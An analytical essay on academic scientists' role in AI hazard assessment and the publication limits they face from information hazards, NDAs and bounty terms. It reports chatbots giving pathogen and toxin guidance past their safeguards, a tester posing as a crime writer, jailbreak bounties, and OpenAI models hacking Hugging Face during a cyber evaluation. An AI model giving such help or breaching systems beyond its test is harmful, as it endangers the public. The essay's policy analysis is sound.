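# Unpublishable Work and Academic Careers in AI Hazard Assessment

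## What AI hazard assessment asks of academic scientists

AI hazard assessment tests whether an AI system could help people cause serious harm. The harms considered here are biological, chemical and cyber. A model might, for example, coach someone through growing a virus or find a way into a hospital's network. The companies that build the largest models run many of these tests themselves, but they also bring in outside scientists, because it takes a virologist to tell whether a virology protocol would work. Demand for that help seems to be rising. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all increasing their work on biological risk testing, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

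Many of these outsiders work at universities, where careers depend on publishing. Many findings from hazard assessment stay unpublished, sometimes because they are dangerous and sometimes because a contract forbids publication. How much this hurts a scientist depends a good deal on which job they took on, since the jobs differ in what they leave the scientist to publish.

### The work itself

The most familiar job is writing questions for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which developers score their models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes one such set, for which biologists submitted more than 100 laboratory protocols. For each protocol, they planted errors, described how the experiment would then turn out, and wrote three short troubleshooting questions. After experts checked one another's work, 52 protocols remained. Every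 expert held a doctorate in a field such as virology or genetics and had at least a year of laboratory experience.

Good questions of this kind are very hard. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 such questions from the non-profit SecureBio. The latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

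In most fields a dataset like that would be a publication in its own right, but in AI hazard assessment it may be published only in part. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) contains 107 evaluations, and its public subset consists of two paired examples. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, and reports that major AI firms already use it before releasing models. The published paper omits the prompt for a task on evading screening.

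Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary or misuser would. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI does this. The company chooses the risks to explore, recruits people who know the subject, and then decides which version of the model they get. An early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, while a nearly finished one shows whether the safeguards work. Some testers follow a list of scenarios and others try whatever occurs to them. They submit a log of prompts and replies, with the type of risk, a severity rating and notes on how they reached that rating. OpenAI can then build automated tests from these prompts, which it reruns on later models.

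The public sees the results, if at all, in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. The card includes summaries of the safety tests, and the developer chooses what goes in it. It may describe the areas tested, the testers' backgrounds and a few examples that influenced decisions.

Scientists are also needed to grade the answers, which takes much the same bench experience as writing the questions. They write the marking scheme, mark answers against it, or check the software that does the marking. Competent people can disagree about how dangerous an answer is. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that Anthropic's model Claude offered Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, a recipe for a toxin that would sterilise rodents. He thought a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily.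 Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, replied that plausible-sounding text is a long way from what someone would need to act. Readers of the article can't tell who was right, and the newspaper did not print the full transcript, which would help them judge.

An uplift study measures how much better people do with a model's help, rather than how good the model is. The basic design is an experiment in which some participants have AI help and others do not. Running one requires trial design, statistics and ethics approval as well as biology, and it produces an effect estimate, a kind of result that journals are used to. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four early examples. The first used three small groups of students and had no internet-only group for comparison. RAND, an American research institute, included such a group in a study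 with 45 participants, and OpenAI ran a version with 100, half of them biologists with doctorates. Neither found a statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give the number of participants, so outside scientists have very little to evaluate.

Those studies concerned planning and information. A more recent one by Scale Labs, with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, used ten computer-based biology tasks, the longest taking up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models beat novices with internet search on nearly all of the tasks and beat trained experts on several benchmarks.

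For cyber risks, the counterpart of the laboratory is a simulated network called a cyber range. Security researchers set up virtual machines that resemble an organisation's systems, plant weaknesses in them and record how far a model gets. This requires someone who has attacked or defended real networks. It also takes a good deal of engineering to keep the model inside the simulation. The Irish Times notes that OpenAI's models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. An August investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the models had been in a cyber evaluation at the time. A test on a range produces a score and logs, and if the model did well, the logs may amount to a record of a successful attack.

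### One trial in full

The best example of hazard assessment done in the open is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners in the laboratory and not only on paper. The skill of interest was reverse genetics, the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

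The team recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the mid-2025 models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (software that blocks dangerous exchanges) switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked individually in a real laboratory over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training, but no protocols and no advice on equipment or materials.

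The five tasks were using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence, and finishing all three was the outcome the team had registered in advance. The virus was harmless and the tasks were not biologically linked, so nobody came near making anything dangerous. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

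Four of the 77 participants with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but nine successes are too few to conclude much. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

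So the researchers reanalysed the data with a model they had not registered beforehand. It pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences between participants, which let them use the many partial successes. They estimated that people with AI help would succeed about 1.4 times as often as people without it on a typical reverse-genetics task. The 95% credible interval, the range to which the model gives a 95% probability, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help might therefore have made people anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. The evidence for a modest uplift is weak, though the analysis gives somewhat stronger reason to doubt a huge one.

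The 5.2% result is also evidence about mid-2025 models. Joe Torres, one of the senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found the same problem in the participants' transcripts. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so 5.2% isn't a reliable forecast for a trial run today.

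Such trials are slow. This one took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026). A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during the trial.

Hazard work is not always secret. Hong and colleagues published their study and put their analysis code online, after an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publishing and authorized it. Two of the funders each had a seat on the board. It presumably helped that the main result is a pair of percentages, from which an attacker would learn nothing about how to grow a virus.

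### How academics come to the work

The most direct way for academic scientists to do this work is under a paid contract. In the summer of 2025 an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, to test a chatbot before its release. The chatbot explained how to modify a pathogen to resist known treatments, and then how to release it through a large public transit system. Relman told this to the New York Times but would not name the chatbot, citing a confidentiality agreement with its maker.

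In a bounty program, a company invites people to try to break its model's safeguards and pays a prize to those who succeed. Ahmad and colleagues count these public challenges as a form of external red teaming, alongside work by academic groups who study how models withstand attack.

Grants suit universities best because scientists normally expect to publish the research they support and because winning a grant is itself an achievement. Hong and colleagues had grants from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, and from two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Sentinel Bio also helped fund *ABC-Bench*.

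A scientist on secondment remains employed by their university while working for a fixed period somewhere else, such as a government institute that tests models. Britain, which already has an AI Security Institute, has now set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A laboratory on that scale will presumably need university biologists.

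Finally, anyone can test a model that is already public. Esvelt does this, sometimes posing as a crime writer looking for a plausible plot, though he has also consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. Independent testers work without a contract, but their results can still be hazardous. Esvelt judged some of his transcripts too dangerous to share even with reporters. Independent testers may also still worry about their careers. A scientist in the American Midwest, whom The Star does not name, asked a Google tool for a protocol for making a virus that once caused a pandemic and received 8,000 words of partly accurate instructions. He requested anonymity because he feared professional reprisal.

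Red teaming also lets academics see models before their peers do. Ahmad and colleagues list this as a problem, since it may give testers an unfair advantage in their own research. For some academics, early access could be worth more than the fee, though it helps only if they can publish the research they do with it.

### What a university counts, and when

Customs vary by country and discipline, but scientific careers are built mainly on published papers, and the order of authors matters. In biology, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last usually leads the group, while those in between get less credit. (Hong and colleagues list twelve authors, of whom the first three share equal credit.) In computer security, papers at the leading conferences count as journal articles do elsewhere. Universities also consider how often later papers cite the work and what grants the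 scientist has won. For senior decisions, they ask established researchers at other institutions for letters assessing the candidate's research, and these letters can cover only work that the researchers are able to read.

Helping with somebody else's study counts for much less. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security sat on the independent committee that decided which participants in the Hong trial had followed the protocol. The work took skill and the trial needed it, but his name appears in the acknowledgements, which scientists do not normally include in their publication lists.

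When academics publish matters as much as what they publish. A postdoctoral researcher, who has a doctorate and a temporary research contract, often has two or three years to produce the papers that will win the next job. In the United States, an assistant professor usually comes up for tenure in about the sixth year and either gets a permanent post or has to leave. Promotion to full professor comes later and on a less fixed schedule. British universities have no American-style tenure clock, but their promotion panels ask for much the same evidence. A year on an uplift trial would take up half of a two-year contract, which may be worthwhile if it produces a paper before the contract ends. A year of red teaming under a confidentiality agreement may bring the same researcher only a fee and an acknowledgement in a system card.

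Before release, a developer most needs to hear about the answers that would really help an attacker, because it has to block them, but those are also the answers least fit to publish. After Relman's tests, the company added some safeguards to its chatbot, although he thought them insufficient, so his finding seems to have had more practical effect than most papers do. Relman is well established and can probably leave it off his publication list without hurting his career. A postdoc with the same finding could tell a hiring committee only that they had once reported a serious problem, without describing it or naming the product.

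## Information hazards and other reasons for secrecy

The reason a scientist can't publish a finding matters, partly because some reasons for secrecy expire within months and others may never expire. The scientist, a company or a government may make the decision. People in biosecurity often call the reason an "information hazard", a term that is broader than it seems.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition excludes false information, which can also do harm. This makes the term awkward to apply to chatbots. If a model gives a beginner a wrong protocol for growing a virus, the protocol is not an information hazard by this definition, but nobody may know it is wrong until someone tries it in a laboratory.

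Hazardous information can take several forms. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which is enough for a skilled person to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent possibility, even one already in print, because it saves an attacker from searching through countless options. A red-teaming transcript could involve all three. Even a system card that named the one kind of weapon a model was unusually good at would create some attention hazard.

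*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2019) describes two historical cases that look like attention hazards. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that the weapons must be useful and began developing its own. Al-Qaeda started a biological programme after noticing how much bioterrorism worried the United States.

Bostrom's catalogue is broad enough to include a firm losing its intellectual property to a competitor and a reader learning how a story ends. Calling something an information hazard in his sense doesn't settle whether anyone should withhold it. RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, uses a narrower term. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) defines an "information hazard of concern" as one that someone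 could misapply with little or no modification, posing a significant threat with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The wording comes from a May 2024 US policy on dual-use research, meaning research that can serve both good and harmful ends. The government has since rescinded that policy, but RAND can still use the definition.

A lot depends on what counts as a minor modification. Esvelt would probably say that Claude's rodent-toxin recipe fits RAND's definition, and Sanderford would probably disagree.

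### Other grounds for secrecy

Scientists also keep findings secret for reasons that have little to do with danger or are only temporarily connected to it. Four of these reasons are common in AI hazard assessment. The table compares them with information hazards in general terms, since contracts and national laws differ.

| Ground | Who decides | When it lapses | What the scientist may still say |
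|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | The scientist, often with an institution, funder or journal | On no fixed date; perhaps when the information is common knowledge or a defence exists | The general result, without the dangerous detail |
| Trade secret | The company | When the information becomes public | Whatever the contract allows |
| Unrepaired flaw | The finder and the product's maker | After a repair or an agreed deadline | Very little at first, and later usually everything |
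| State classification | The government | When the government declassifies the material | Whatever the government clears |
| Test questions | The benchmark's owner | When the owner retires the test | The method, the scores and a few sample questions |

A trade secret might be the way a company's safeguards work, or what an unreleased model can do. Valda Vinson of *Science* said at a 2025 workshop that editors often reject intellectual property as grounds for withholding data, though authors may keep their code proprietary (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). A scientist who withholds data to protect a company's trade secrets could therefore fail to meet a journal's requirements.

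A red-teaming transcript can reveal both an unrepaired flaw and an information hazard. The flaw is that a particular prompt gets past the model's safeguards. Once the company has blocked that prompt, it is of little use against that model, and the tester could reasonably publish it. But if the model's answer correctly explains how to make a pathogen resist treatment, the answer will still be hazardous after the repair.

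Classification affects fewer academics. Lewis and colleagues note that American policy since 1985 has been to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. In *Anonymous answers*, a collection published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, one biosecurity expert explained that people on government contracts must classify new vulnerabilities they discover, following a guide. Scientists can therefore be surprised to find that an idea they thought of unaided has become secret.

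Benchmark owners hide their questions, whatever the subject, because a model trained on them could score well from memory. There is a separate case for keeping some biological data out of training. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) point out that the data used to train a biological model shape what it can do, including things of biosecurity concern. A hard virology question with a correct answer might be secret for both reasons, and retiring the test would remove only the concern about memorization.

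These grounds for secrecy are easy to confuse, and the confusion sometimes benefits whoever is withholding the information. Another of the 80,000 Hours experts complained that a few people had used worries about information hazards to gain a great deal of influence in biosecurity. That is one anonymous opinion, and it doesn't concern AI companies. But a company could describe an embarrassing test result as hazardous, and outsiders couldn't check the claim without seeing the result.

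### The argument for withholding

Where the danger is genuine, the case for withholding a finding usually rests on four premises:

1. The finding lowers a barrier for someone who would do harm.
2. That person would not soon get it elsewhere.
3. Defenders can learn of it privately.
4. Nobody can undo its release.

A mousepox study published in 2001 helps to test these reasons for secrecy. Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice gave the mousepox virus a gene that affects the immune system, and the altered virus killed mice that had been vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that the same change might let smallpox defeat its vaccine.

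Whether a finding makes an attack easier depends on what the attacker already has. Lewis and colleagues would call information highly risky only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm already widely available. Most attacks need several pieces of knowledge, and the most hazardous piece is the one hardest to find, which may be a hands-on technique that scientists seldom write down. Lewis and colleagues think the mousepox paper gave anyone who wanted to make vaccine-resistant smallpox a fairly large piece of the knowledge they would need.

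Published research has helped would-be attackers before. Atanda and colleagues recount how al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, copied methods from leading journals. His group set up a rudimentary laboratory and began growing anthrax bacteria, but never managed the large-scale release it planned.

One of the 80,000 Hours experts doubts that mentioning a possible attack helps anyone much, because skilled attackers can read the literature themselves and unskilled ones will struggle to use the idea. This reasoning seems incomplete, since some people could carry out an attack that they would never have thought of. A chatbot that coached beginners through the difficult steps would increase the number of such people, though Hong and colleagues found only weak evidence that mid-2025 models did so.

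The second premise is about timing and rediscovery. Two other scientists at the Australian researchers' institution argued that anyone could have predicted the mousepox result. If they were right, a capable weapons programme learned little from the paper, but a finding that experts can predict may still be new to amateurs. Lewis and colleagues therefore ask who the likely attackers are. Scientists can share easily rediscovered findings widely if the attackers are few and sophisticated, because such attackers probably know them already, but publishing even an easy finding may be risky if there are many unskilled attackers, since many of them would never have discovered it themselves.

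In AI hazard assessment, how much withholding a transcript protects also depends on whether the model is public. Anyone can put Esvelt's questions to a public chatbot, so withholding his transcripts does less to keep the answers from an attacker. Withholding Relman's does more because his model was not public, at least if the company has fixed the problem he found. Even with a public model, an attacker has to know what to ask and which parts of the answer to believe, and an expert's annotated transcript would show both.

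Steinn Sigurðsson, who works with a large server for preprints (papers posted before peer review), criticized restrictions at the National Academies workshop, saying they usually only delay the spread of information. A delay can be valuable if someone uses it to prepare a vaccine or repair a model, but otherwise the scientist has given up a publication for very little benefit.

The third premise therefore matters, because somebody has to tell the people who could use the time. AI hazard assessment has an advantage over much of biology here, because one obvious defender is the company that makes the model, as in Relman's case. But other developers may have models with the same weakness, and a tester under a confidentiality agreement may not be free to warn them.

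Private warnings also don't reach defenders whom nobody has thought to contact. The Australian government judged it safer to publish the mousepox work partly because another group might otherwise add a similar gene to a contagious virus without realising what it could create. Nobody could have warned that group privately, because nobody knew who it would be. Publication also prompted work on drugs against smallpox, since the paper suggested that the vaccine alone might not be enough. When scientists later withheld the genetic sequence of a reportedly new botulinum toxin, they limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment.

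Even known defenders may not get the information they need. Companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, but one 80,000 Hours expert said that the American government gives them only some of the sequences it considers dangerous. The expert called this probably the best argument against worrying about information hazards. The government expert who described the classification rules thought that university researchers, for their part, struggle to get sensitive findings to people who could act on them.

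The fourth premise is harder to dispute. Once a paper is online, people and AI systems can copy it, and Sigurðsson warned that removing material later draws attention to it. Sean Ekins, who runs a drug-discovery company, told the same workshop about a paper in which he and his colleagues had used their AI model to design molecules resembling known toxins. Despite efforts to censor the article, it went online by mistake and stayed freely available for a month. People later contacted him hoping to use the technology for chemical weapons, and he refused.

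A scientist who withholds a paper can still publish it later, which is a good reason to wait when the hazard is uncertain. But waiting can also do permanent damage, for example if a treatment arrives too late or a postdoc's contract ends. Lewis and colleagues observe that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers decided not to publish.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because publication may have benefits unrelated to defence, and these might outweigh a small risk. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued at the National Academies workshop that science should be open by default, with controlled access only for very specific needs. He had in mind AI models for biology, which have advanced quickly partly because researchers shared their work.

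The argument is more convincing for parts of a study than for the whole study. Lewis and colleagues propose releasing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones, instead of choosing between openness and secrecy. For example, authors might check who is asking for the details, or describe a discovery without explaining how to misuse it. Hong and colleagues could publish their success rates under this approach, but a corrected protocol for a dangerous virus would probably have to stay with a small group.

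Decisions about secrecy are best made early, because a public quarrel over a finished paper draws attention to the dangerous part. As Bostrom notes, an adversary who sees someone trying to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable.

### One finding through RAND's procedure

The Meselson Center's procedure begins before a project has funding. Atanda and colleagues designed it for the Center's own research and tried it on RAND projects. They warn that scientists would have to adapt it for laboratory work. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed.

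Suppose that green ponds are a biosecurity problem, and that a team at the Center wants to test whether a chatbot can help beginners turn a neighbour's pond green with harmless algae. While drafting the proposal, the lead scientist fills in the Part I form, which usually takes less than half an hour. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known one or make an existing one worse. Answering "no" would let the scientist skip the detailed questions about the hazard. The scientist answers "maybe", so they must describe the worrying information (a set of prompts and the recipe they produce), who would be likely to misuse it (resentful neighbours) and how severe the harm would be (a weekend of cleaning).

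The scientist also explains how the team will reduce the risk and what it plans to publish. The form also covers benefits, including any unrelated to the hazard. For example, pond owners might learn to prevent algae, and fish farmers might learn to grow it. The Center's leaders read the form with the draft proposal. They may consult what RAND calls an independent review entity, a panel of experts from inside and outside the organisation, and they can stop the project or require precautions.

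If the project goes ahead, the team completes Part II within eight weeks of starting and no later than the project's midpoint. By then it should have a better idea of what it is finding. Part II has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Some concern the probability of misuse, which the team rates from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain). Others concern the consequences, including whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it to the culprit. On these questions, the team can answer that it doesn't know.

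Suppose the team scores the four probability questions 2, 3, 3 and 4, which average 3. It scores the impact on a similar scale, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and its scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 average 2. A further step converts the averages into "anchored" scores, which we can assume are also 3 and 2. The team then looks up this pair in a five-by-five matrix of probability and impact.

Atanda and colleagues use the same pair in their example, which falls into the intermediate-risk group. The team may continue, but it should publish its results without the methodology or any sensitive datasets. Readers would learn how many beginners succeeded but not which prompts they used. A low-risk project would face no restrictions. If the project were high-risk, the team could finish it but share the results only with selected people who needed them. Atanda and colleagues recommend not doing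 critical-risk research at all.

At the end of the project, before publication, the team fills in both forms again. The reviewers compare the new answers with the old ones and look for unexpected hazards. If the team had discovered late that its prompts also worked for public swimming pools, the impact score would have risen and the leaders might have held back more. A junior scientist could therefore spend a year expecting a paper and then have much of it withheld at the final review. The risk group isn't binding, since the panel only advises the leaders, who also weigh the written answers and the benefits.

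The matrix groups together risks whose expected harms differ greatly, a weakness that its designers acknowledge and that is worst for unlikely catastrophes. If an event would kill a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths at a probability of 1% and 100 deaths at 0.01%, yet the matrix puts both cases in the same row. Many of the worst findings in AI hazard assessment will presumably be of this kind. Atanda and colleagues recommend especially careful judgement in such cases, perhaps with a direct calculation of expected harm, but it is hard to see where a reviewer would get a reliable probability for that calculation.

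### When reviewers disagree

If nobody can calculate a paper's risk, what gets published depends heavily on who reviews it. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a synthetic DNA company, gave an example at the National Academies workshop. His company and Microsoft had written a report on how AI-designed proteins could evade the checks on DNA orders, and published it only after a long review of the risks. The reviewers' opinions varied widely and tended to follow their personal tolerance for risk. Diggans said the most cautious reviewers could have outsized influence because authors keep removing information until every reviewer is satisfied.

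A journal or company that adds expert reviewers to be thorough may end up with a shorter paper, even if none of the reviewers is unusually timid. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a given paragraph, and one objection is enough to remove it, the paragraph has a 90% chance of surviving one reviewer, a 59% chance with five, and a 35% chance with ten. These numbers are only illustrative, because real reviewers influence one another.

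The opposite problem arises when several people hold the same information and each can publish it alone. The least cautious person then decides for everyone, which Crawford, Adamson and Ladish mention as an instance of the "unilateralist's curse". Requiring every reviewer to agree protects against this, but it also lets any one of them block publication.

Experts don't always disagree. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins, told the workshop that his outside reviewers had agreed fairly easily. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. That's plausible, but these are two anecdotes about different products, and a narrow question might produce agreement by leaving out the risks people disagree about.

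More expertise may not help much either. The eleven established experts in the 80,000 Hours collection disagree widely. One thinks that people with sensitive information should be significantly less conservative, while another would disclose it publicly only when absolutely necessary. Diggans pointed out that reviewers can't settle such questions by experiment, since they can't make the suspect proteins to test whether they would be good weapons. He wanted a shared vocabulary and more formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant hazard. RAND's scores provide some of that vocabulary, but two reviewers could still fill in the same form differently.

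### Biosecurity and computer security

Computer security also deals with dangerous findings, but its norms are much more open. Researchers try to break into systems, tell the manufacturer what they found, and commonly publish the details after about 90 days or once a fix is available, often with enough information for others to find similar flaws. Many biosecurity specialists would consider it reckless to handle a new way of making a pathogen this way.

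Both sides have good reasons. Publishing a software flaw tends to lead to a repair, because the manufacturer can fix it, often within weeks, and users can then install the update. A deadline for publication puts pressure on companies that would rather leave a flaw alone, and publication teaches other programmers to avoid the same mistake. Software flaws can still do harm. Lewis and colleagues point out that a single person could exploit a weakness in a banking program, whereas even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to something like a state.

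No manufacturer can issue a patch for a weakness in the human body. A vaccine may take years, a general defence may be impossible, and protecting everyone in the meantime could be enormously expensive. Information can also become more hazardous after it is published. Crawford and colleagues give the example of the smallpox genome, which scientists put online before DNA synthesis was cheap and easy. Publishing it wasn't especially dangerous at the time, but the genome is more useful to an attacker now.

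Biologists outside biosecurity are often more open than computer scientists because they have worked mainly on natural diseases, which cannot exploit published research. Some people have also long argued that openness makes a country safer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, a co-author of the Lewis paper, reminded the National Academies workshop that an American committee considering physics research during the Cold War had preferred security through open scientific achievement to security through secrecy. She blamed barriers to research for some gaps in scientists' knowledge of H5N1 bird flu. Secrecy can also let careless work continue. In the early 1970s a graduate student told other students about her laboratory's plan to combine a tumour virus with bacterial DNA. A colleague's objection alerted the laboratory's researchers to dangers that, according to Crawford and colleagues, they had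 not fully thought through.

AI hazard assessment borrows publication norms from both computer security and virology. If a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can fix it, so a tester could publish a successful prompt after a deadline, as with any software flaw. A deadline would achieve much less with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because the developer can't fix the copies already in circulation. In cyber testing, a log of an attack on weaknesses planted in a simulated network may reveal little about real systems. If a model finds a new flaw in widely used software, however, the tester can report it to the software's maker and usually expect to publish within months. A virologist who has obtained a working protocol for a dangerous virus from a chatbot has no expected publication date, even if the company fixes the chatbot the same day.

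## Non-disclosure terms in assessment contracts

Scientists who test a chatbot for its developer usually sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information. The agreement may cover findings that would not help an attacker, such as a low test score.

Some contracts give the developer a right to read a draft and comment within a set time, but no power to stop publication. Others give the developer that power, called a publication veto. Even a veto that the developer seldom uses is a problem for an academic, who can't know at the start of the work whether it will lead to a paper. Other important terms cover what information is confidential and for how long, who owns the findings, and whether the scientist may mention the job at all.

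It is hard to say which terms are typical. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually grant access to non-public information through custom contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence what assessors publish and when. OpenAI, however, has made some of its contract wording public.

### OpenAI's assessment contracts

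OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outsiders who assess models before release. The excerpts are illustrative and seem to come from more than one contract, since their vocabulary varies, so a given scientist may have agreed to only some of these terms.

The very broad definition of confidential information covers the terms of the agreement, the assessor's own work product, and anything the assessor learns about OpenAI's business, technology or research while doing the work. It excludes information that is already public, that the assessor already had, or that someone else was entitled to pass on. Read literally, the definition would stop an assessor from showing the contract to a colleague to ask whether it was normal.

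Either the assessor keeps the work product or OpenAI licenses it back for non-commercial research, academic publication and teaching. In principle, a biologist could therefore use their own test questions in a later study. But any publication must leave out confidential information, and OpenAI must approve it in writing beforehand. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it may well keep to that. However, the published wording sets no deadline for a reply and no limit on the grounds for refusal, so it gives OpenAI a veto over publication.

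Outputs from non-public models are confidential too, along with anything the assessor discovered by using them. Whether a model counts as non-public depends on its status on the proposed publication date. The definition applies to each version and snapshot separately, so a scientist who tests a model in June and submits a paper after its launch in July escapes this restriction only if the tested version is public. Biosecurity and cybersecurity testers have examined OpenAI's models both with and without safeguards, and the company may never release the version without them. A biologist's results on the safeguarded version could therefore become publishable at launch, with approval, while the results on the other version stayed confidential.

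In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets. A two-year wait is tolerable for a full professor, but a postdoc on a two-year contract who received the information in the third month could not discuss it until month 27, three months after the job ended.

The same excerpt exempts academic publications based on the public version of a model. It also exempts information that the assessor's organisation develops independently, but only if the people who develop it have had no access to OpenAI's secrets. A company can meet this condition by keeping two teams apart, but a lone academic can't. A virologist who saw a surprising result before a model's release, and then had a similar idea for a study of another model, might struggle to show that the idea was independent.

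Assessors can get approval to publish. OpenAI lists reports that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after it had reviewed them. But these are specialist AI testing organisations, which probably have more bargaining power than a postdoc.

### Red teamers and bounty hunters

Individual experts have often worked for OpenAI under looser arrangements. In its 2023 invitation to join its Red Teaming Network of paid outside experts, OpenAI promised that membership would not stop anyone from publishing their own research, but warned that projects were often under NDA or could remain confidential indefinitely. OpenAI noted that it had published many red-teaming findings itself, in system cards and blog posts. The company can therefore publish a finding under its own name while the person who made it is unable to write about it.

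Non-disclosure terms matter less when the work is brief. OpenAI said that some members might contribute only 5 to 10 hours in a year, and few scientists would publish less because of a day's work. The terms do more harm to a scientist's publication record if the work takes months or overlaps with their own research.

The company's biology bounties are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which opened in July, offered $25,000 for the first "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that would get the model to answer a whole set of biological and chemical safety questions. An NDA covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), launched in September, and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), launched in April, used the same NDA wording. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into a continuing private programme and raised the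 top reward from $25,000 to $50,000, but kept the NDA requirement. None of the four announcements contains an expiry date for the NDA or an exception for academic papers.

This makes the bounty terms stricter in one respect than the contracts for testing secret models. OpenAI had already deployed ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 when it opened their bounties, and at least some contracted assessors may publish what they find in a public version. Keeping a working jailbreak quiet until OpenAI has repaired the safeguards makes sense. The reason for an NDA to also cover the number of failed attempts, which "findings" presumably includes, is less obvious.

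In ordinary computer security, collecting a bounty need not rule out publishing. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) report in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that papers describing attacks used to be controversial but are now common at security conferences. A security academic who enters a biology bounty gives up a standard kind of publication.

### What other assessors may publish

METR has described in unusual detail the terms under which it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR had an informal understanding that these teams were checking for confidential information and intellectual property, not approving its conclusions about safety. It reports that the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone, and that it could freely publish anything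 based only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI would have had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carries the same notice. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was removed from an earlier report, on GPT-5, after its review: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He too said the conclusions were unaffected.

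So a veto can be fairly harmless in practice. But METR would be difficult to silence, since it publishes regularly and people would notice if it stopped. A postdoc who relied on an informal understanding with a friendly contact at the company would have much less protection if that contact left.

Some later agreements are better. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents causing harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence went into the public one, but none had editorial control, according to METR's own summary. The public report opens with a statement that nobody had redacted anything important to the conclusions, except where noted.

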